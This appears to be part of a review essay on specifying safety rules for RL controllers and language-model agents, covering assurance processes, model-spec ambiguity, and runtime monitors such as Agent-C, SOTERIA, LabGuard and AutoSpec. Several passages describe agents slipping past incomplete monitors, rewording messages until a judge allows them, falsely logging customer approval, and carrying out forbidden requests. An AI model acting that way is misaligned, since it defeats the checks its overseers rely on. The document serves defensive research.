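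A policy can satisfy a rule vacuously, by avoiding the situations in which the rule applies. For example, a robot that never leaves its dock will probably never break a rule about stopping near people. Training can produce such policies because avoiding those situations may be easier than learning to obey the rule. The policies that Berducci and colleagues trained from a single formula may be examples. When walking past obstacles, they were safe in 98% of runs, the best figure for that task, but they never reached the target. Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties can lead an agent to stay still. In their robot task, an agent that acted at random had few violations because it hardly moved.

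A low violation rate therefore means little without the rate of task success and a count of how often the rule applied.

Constraints can also conflict with the task. Many of these training methods multiply a violation score by a weight and subtract the result from the reward, raising the weight while the average score is above a set limit. If deliveries must arrive within five minutes and the only route is full of people, no weight will satisfy both the deadline and the safety constraint, and changing it only affects which one is violated. A realisability check can reveal some of these conflicts beforehand, but usually not those that depend on how crowded the corridor is. The ward manager should decide which requirement to relax, but she can do so only if someone tells her about the conflict.

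### Safety requirements in an assurance process

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing procedure for machine learning to trained controllers and call it AMLAS-RL. Its six stages produce the evidence for an argument that a system is safe enough to use:

1. Allocate safety requirements to the learned component.
2. Translate them into a form that the training engineers can use.
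3. Write plans for training, for internal tests and for verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.
4. Train the controller, and record the reward function and other design choices.
5. Verify it.
6. Integrate it into the whole system, and log its failures.

If a requirement fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage. The process assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct, and the evidence for this has to come from the wider safety case. A controlled language would be most useful in that first stage and in the translation that follows.

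The researchers applied the process to a simulated delivery vehicle. A hazard study had found a substantial risk to the goods after about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, "cumulatively". The resulting requirement was that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". This omits "cumulatively", so a reader could apply the limit to each visit separately. The tests measured the average total time in unsafe zones per mission, so many missions could exceed the limit even if the average did not. The team had decided that the requirements needed no further translation. With an exact language, the team would have had to choose whether the limit applied to each visit, each mission's total, or the average total across missions.

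| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones (average) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every test except the one that started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, where it missed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its plans. The problem did not show up in the averages over random starts, which supports having a separate team look for hard cases. The pass on the first requirement is also uncertain, because a result of 60.2% over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%.

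The paper's formulas show how easily a specification can go wrong. It numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, but the printed properties require state 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and state 3 with at most 0.1. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions and seldom arrive. The printed reward also subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. Both are presumably misprints, because the reported results fit the intended versions. The error in the first property would have been much harder to overlook if it had been written as "Vehicle shall with probability >= 0.6 eventually satisfy collided".

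### The missing test of the whole chain

A short search, mostly of preprints, found no experiment in which non-experts wrote constraints in a controlled language and researchers then measured a trained policy's violations of them. HazardWorld comes closest, since lay people wrote its texts and the researchers counted the trained agents' violations. But the texts were in free English, and the writers described constraints that somebody else had chosen. Prakash and colleagues used structured language, which is closer to a controlled language, but they studied how to train the agent, not whether people can write the constraints. Jayaraman's 2025 slides, *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*, list both generating specifications from natural language and adding safety constraints as future work.

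Such an experiment would have to do more than count violations at the end, because an error at any step could cause them. Yang and colleagues' test with the true forbidden squares suggests how to find the faulty step. Researchers could replace the output of one step at a time with a correct version, such as an expert's formula in place of the nurse's or people's true positions in place of the detector's output, and measure how far violations fall.

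## Written rules for language-model agents

Suppose a hospital ward uses a language-model agent to answer messages, look up patients' records and order supplies. The agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "open record" or "send email" that the model calls by writing their names and arguments. The ward manager could write a rule in her own words in the agent's instructions, such as "Confirm who is asking before you open a patient's record", so it isn't obvious what a restricted language would add.

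Developers can train or instruct a language-model agent with principles written in ordinary prose. These can cover almost anything, but nobody can be sure how the model will interpret them. Developers can also write rules in a small formal language and have a separate program check each action before it takes effect. These rules have a fixed meaning but cover only what the program can observe.

### How far models agree on what a principle means

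In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 learned that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown and that a couple in the lift wanted to go down to the lobby. It decided to lock them in. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there now risked more harm than good. GPT-4's reading of this plain-English law isn't absurd, but few people would have predicted it.

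Researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and reworded each as a requirement on a single response. Five open models then judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the response is, for example, a pasta recipe.

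Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicting principles. They used language models to write more than 410,000 requests that each pit two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. Three language models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models being judged.

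All five models broke the spec in 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and in 5.1% of the requests on which they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as a sign of faults in the spec, since five different answers ought to include an acceptable one if one exists. Some examples do look like contradictions. Under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and avoid giving dangerous help, but for some research questions a model breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses. However, all five models can also break a clear rule, so the 5.1% isn't a count of contradictions.

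Disagreements among the judges are more direct evidence of ambiguity, because all three read the same spec and the same answers. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. One answer gave a parent a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The two judges differed over what honesty requires, as people would.

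### What rewording a principle changes

Zhang and colleagues didn't rewrite anything. He, Nadeem and colleagues did, for five of the principles. They told one judge model to apply each principle in 12 ways adapted from legal practice, such as reading it narrowly or by its purpose. If $p$ is the share of the 12 readings under which a response complies, the disagreement is the entropy

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

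which is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting reading out of 12 gives about 0.41. Another model proposed small changes of wording, and the researchers tested the best ones on 5,000 new conversations.

| "Your response must …" | Revised version, in short | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
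| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain anything that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.34 | 0.02 |

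Disagreement nearly vanished after the revisions, but the first three turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, a pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader would fail it under the original wording but pass it under the new one. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this change probably explains much of the improvement. It also weakens the principle, because a model that described torture without criticizing it would violate the original but comply with the revision. The paper acknowledges that the meaning changed, although its discussion swaps the two versions. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

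Low entropy also doesn't show which way the readings agree. If all 12 readings found that no ordinary answer "prioritizes actions that reduce global risks", the entropy would be zero but the principle would be useless. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings don't necessarily match what the rule's author intended. They also didn't train a model on the revised principles, so nobody knows whether it would behave better.

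Telling every judge which interpretive strategy to use, without changing the wording, also reduced disagreement. The judges this time were five different models, and for some principles only a few of the strategies helped. Like the "if and only if" definition in EARS, the instruction works only for readers who have it in front of them, which is easier to arrange for a model than for a person.

### From a rule to a blocked action

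Agent-C is a system for rules of the second kind, which a program checks. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built it for agents that call tools, and tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. One of the shop's policies is that the agent must confirm a customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. In Agent-C's language, the part of this that concerns looking up orders has the form

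before(get_order_details(order), True, f: find_user_id_by_email(any email), output(f) == owner of the order)

where "True" means that the rule applies to every order. (The original also requires that the lookup succeeded and the order exists, and a similar clause can cover names and postcodes.) Agent-C translates it into first-order logic:

$$\forall t\,\big(tool_t = details \to \exists t' < t\,(tool_{t'} = find\_user \land output_{t'} = owner(order_t))\big)$$

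Whenever the agent opens an order at step $t$, it must have looked up a user at some earlier step $t'$, and that user must own the order.

Agent-C's language has only a handful of keywords, but one is easy to misread. In Agent-C, "before(A, B)" means that the agent must have done B before it does A, while most English speakers would take it to mean that A comes before B. The students who misused "after" in Electrum had similar trouble with a keyword that looked like English.

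In one τ-bench task, a customer called Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a camera. Agent-C deals with the agent's next move roughly as follows:

1. The model begins to write a call to get_order_details, and Agent-C reads off the tool's name and arguments.
2. It looks up who owns the order in the shop's database.
3. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far and asks a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a formula, whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule.
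4. None can, because nobody has been identified. Agent-C discards the text of the call and has the model write another.
5. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C gives it an error message instead, which the model sees at its next step.

With open models, Agent-C can go back to the point where the call began. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C has to request a new answer from scratch. Either way, the shop never executes the forbidden call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, provided the database is correct and nothing else changes it in the meantime. Like a shield for a robot controller, the check doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

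### The same policy as prose and as checked rules

Every agent worked under the same policy, so the tests come close to comparing the two uses of written rules. The table gives results for the 115 ordinary shop tasks.

| Model | How the policy applied | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | In the prompt only | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | A second model judged each action by the English policy | 77% | 10% |
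| Qwen3-32B | An older rule language, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | In the prompt only | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In the prompt only | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |

Stronger models followed the prose policy much better, and the models of late 2026 would probably do better still. But on the airline tasks, even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy about 30% of the time. In 17 additional shop tasks written for the study, a customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks with the policy in its prompt, and in none with Agent-C.

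I wouldn't put much weight on the 100% compliance score. If the researchers measured compliance against the same rules that Agent-C enforces, the theorem guarantees that score, whatever the rules leave out. Two other results are better evidence. No agent carried out any of the harmful actions that the researchers had listed by hand, and the agents completed more tasks with Agent-C than with the policy only in the prompt. The two closed models completed slightly more, and Qwen3-32B completed about twice as many.

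Some of the printed rules leave out details of the policy they translate. For example, the shop may refund a purchase only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal condition, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It omits "existing", so a customer could name a card that isn't in the account, unless the refund tool refuses it.

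The signals can also be wrong. The agent must get the customer's approval before it cancels an order, and the rule checks that it has called a tool named action_confirmed. Because the agent makes that call itself, it could report an approval that the customer never gave. One approval at any earlier point also satisfies the rule, so the agent may still cancel the order after the customer says yes and then changes their mind.

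### When a model drafts the rules

Few ward managers would write rules in Agent-C's language, but a language model might do it for them. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's English policy, a list of the tools and one annotated example, and had it write the rules. On the ordinary shop tasks, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B achieved 100% compliance and completed 42% of tasks, both with these rules and with the researchers' own. They conclude that language models can make formal rules accessible to people who can't write them.

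The only pair of rules that the paper prints side by side is less reassuring. Both rules govern the tool that opens a customer's personal details. The human-written rule requires the agent to have identified the customer whose details it opens. The machine-written rule is much longer but only requires the agent to have identified some customer. As printed, it would let Sophia see Ethan's address after proving her own identity. The paper describes both versions as correct. Its test couldn't have revealed the difference, because customers in ordinary tasks ask about themselves. Models translating requirements into temporal logic also tended to leave out the prohibition. In both cases, the result looks stricter than the right answer because it contains more conditions.

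A newer system, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), adds a human check at this point. A language model drafts the rules, and the researchers then go through the policy clause by clause to check that each enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. Before the agent acts, it also has to write a plan, which a verifier checks against the rules. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan for cancelling a flight because the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the journey. If the agent later strays and the monitor blocks it, the agent can use the plan to find another way forward. On 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA's agents never broke a formal rule and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. A hospital would find the clause-by-clause review hardest to copy, since the reviewer has to read both the policy and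 the logic.

### Laboratory rules and rules that learn from feedback

LabGuard applies checked rules to robots that handle chemicals. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, start from sentences in safety manuals and similar sources, such as a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." (Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of household bleach, and mixing the two releases chlorine gas.) A trained language model fills in six fields:

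| Field | Value for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

A compiler turns the fields into a monitor, which compares each action the robot proposes with the contents of the containers. The fields serve the same purpose as the slots of a FRETISH sentence, but a model fills them in and no author reads the result back.

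The translation is still weak. On rules from a source the model hadn't seen in training, it identified the relevant actions fairly well (an F1 score of 79 out of 100) but reproduced the condition exactly only 23% of the time. Exact matching is a harsh measure, but the results in the simulated laboratory were also weak. With the finished system's monitors in place, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8%. The 39.5% given for comparison in the abstract is the rate with monitors written by an untrained version of the model, not the rate without monitors. A simple program that searched the rules for set patterns did better than the untrained model, at 34.2%. The compiler rejects any rule it can't turn into a monitor, which is better than guessing but leaves the hazard unmonitored unless somebody notices.

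AutoSpec takes existing rules and revises them. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, point out that users constantly approve or reject what their agents do, and that these decisions show where a rule is wrong. Suppose a rule blocks every command that deletes files, and users keep marking the deletion of temporary files as safe. AutoSpec collects the runs that the rule misjudged, finds which of its 16 to 24 basic properties best separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones, and tries small edits. It might end up with

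$$destructive \land \neg temporary\_file$$

which blocks destructive commands unless they concern a temporary file. The program keeps an edit only if the rules then fit all the labelled runs better.

On 291 labelled runs, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that execute code and 0.93 for agents in simulated homes. An F1 of 1 means that every alarm is justified and every unsafe run is caught. This approach suits lay people, who only have to say whether a run was acceptable, but the quality of the rules depends on which runs those people see. The new exception, for example, will seem harmless if nobody in those runs hid something important among the temporary files. The rules also check one event at a time. The paper's example of a danger that fixed rules miss is an agent that reads a password and then contacts an outside server. AutoSpec could catch this only if somebody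 had supplied a property that records the password being read.

Practitioners rated the revised rules far more interpretable and trustworthy than neural classifiers, but classifiers are easy to beat on these measures because they flag a run without giving a reason. The ratings don't include a comparison with plain English. People can also find a rule clear without noticing that it is wrong, as the Volvo practitioners did with the misplaced "or".

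### How strong the evidence is overall

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a computer, had the right meaning. The benchmark is probably Planetarium (2024), on which GPT-4o's published score is also 24.8%.

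We can infer little from the range about safety rules for current agents. A planning problem lists the objects in a scene, where each one starts and where it should end up, and one wrong fact makes the whole translation wrong. A rule such as "identify the customer first" has far fewer parts. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and newer models translated most one-sentence requirements into temporal logic correctly. Planetarium's more useful finding is that nearly all of GPT-4o's translations were grammatical, so the errors could not be detected from the grammar.

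Another of the review's findings seems to contradict Agent-C's results. In one study of τ-bench tasks, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. With Agent-C, agents completed up to 80% of the shop tasks under the full policy. I suspect much of the difference comes from the 6% of unsafe actions that the monitor missed. An agent that keeps trying will eventually find a gap in an incomplete set of checks, but blocking every forbidden route with an explanation pushes it towards the permitted one.

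The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because a claim rests on one or two studies. Their review also has gaps. One person did the original screening, and a repeated search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

### EARS for coding agents

Amazon's coding tool Kiro uses a controlled language in a third way. A user describes a feature in ordinary words, and Kiro drafts a list of requirements in the EARS style, such as "When a user submits the form with invalid data, the system shall show an error next to each field." The user corrects the list, and the agent then designs and writes the software from it. The user doesn't have to learn the EARS templates because the model applies them when it writes the draft.

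The agent reads the finished requirements as English, so EARS gives them no exact meaning at this stage. Any benefit comes from pausing to check the requirements. A list of separate sentences, each with a trigger and a response, is easier to check than a paragraph and easier to turn into tests. But a model can still make up a detail to fill a slot, or drop a word such as "only". Kiro's later analysis of requirements with a solver addresses some of these errors.

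None of the studies described here tests the same coding agent on the same requirements written in EARS and in equally careful prose, and compares the number of errors in the resulting software. It is therefore unclear whether the EARS templates help or whether any reviewed list of requirements would work as well.

### Which rules a program can check

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically which rules a program can enforce by checking each action before the agent takes it. The program must be able to tell from the actions so far and the proposed one that the rule is about to be broken, and it can't undo an action the agent has already taken. It can therefore enforce only safety constraints in the formal sense, and only those whose conditions it can evaluate. The table applies this to the ward's agent.

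| Rule | What the program needs | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the caller before opening a record | The list of earlier tool calls | Yes |
| Spend at most £500 a day on supplies | A running total and a clock | Yes |
| Send nothing once the manager has withdrawn permission | A record of the withdrawal | Yes |
| Never email patients' details to an outside address | A list of addresses, and a judgement of what counts as patients' details | Only as well as it can judge |
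| Tell the ward about every order sooner or later | Control over what the agent does next | No |
| Don't mislead relatives about a patient's condition | The truth, and what the relatives will conclude | No |

The rule about telling the ward is a liveness constraint. When the agent places an order, the program can't determine whether the agent will report it later, and by the time the agent has clearly failed to do so, the order has gone out. The manager can often restate such a rule so that the program can enforce it. With "After placing an order, do nothing else until you have told the ward", the program can block everything except the message.

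The rule about emails combines an exact check with a judgment. Whether an address is on the list is a matter of fact, but something has to judge whether "the lady in bed four is doing better" counts as a patient's details. That is usually another language model, which will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that every way of using the model's score involves a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Error rates measured on old recordings may also not hold, because blocking an email changes what the agent tries next. For example, it may reword the email until the judge allows it. A cautious manager would therefore rely mainly on the exact check, for example by blocking all emails to outside addresses unless a member of staff approves them.

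### Where prose is the better choice

Requirements about honesty, proportion and harm in context are hard to state this way, and better notation would not solve the problem. "The agent shall never satisfy misleading" is valid FRETISH, but the whole difficulty is deciding when "misleading" is true, as with the dressing robot's "appropriate" request. The two judges of the home-school curriculum would disagree about that variable just as they disagreed about the prose.

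Replacing the principle with something checkable can make matters worse. Suppose the hospital doesn't want its agent to alarm relatives, so it bans any message containing the word "dying". The agent could obey the ban and still tell a daughter that her mother is "comfortable" on the day the daughter should be travelling to the hospital. The original principle, that the agent should tell relatives the truth with care and within what the patient has agreed to, gives a capable model a chance of getting this right. It also covers situations its writers didn't foresee. Legislators leave some laws open for this reason, as He, Nadeem and colleagues note, but courts, precedents and appeals then limit how far an interpretation can stray. Nothing comparable limits a model that interprets its own principles, so an open principle is riskier when a model applies it than when a civil servant does.

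The risk is easier to accept when mistakes are reversible. If the agent words a message badly, a nurse can ring the relative and correct it, but she can't recall a record sent to the wrong person. A hospital could reasonably write its rules on tone and judgement in prose and put checks on the tools that disclose information, spend money or delete data.

Prose principles can also be made more precise without turning them into logic. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find where a principle needs a definition, an example or an explicit exception. A ward manager could do this on a small scale by giving several models the same principle and the same 20 awkward messages from relatives, then writing down what she would have wanted wherever their answers differ. This is similar to judging runs on which two formulas disagree.
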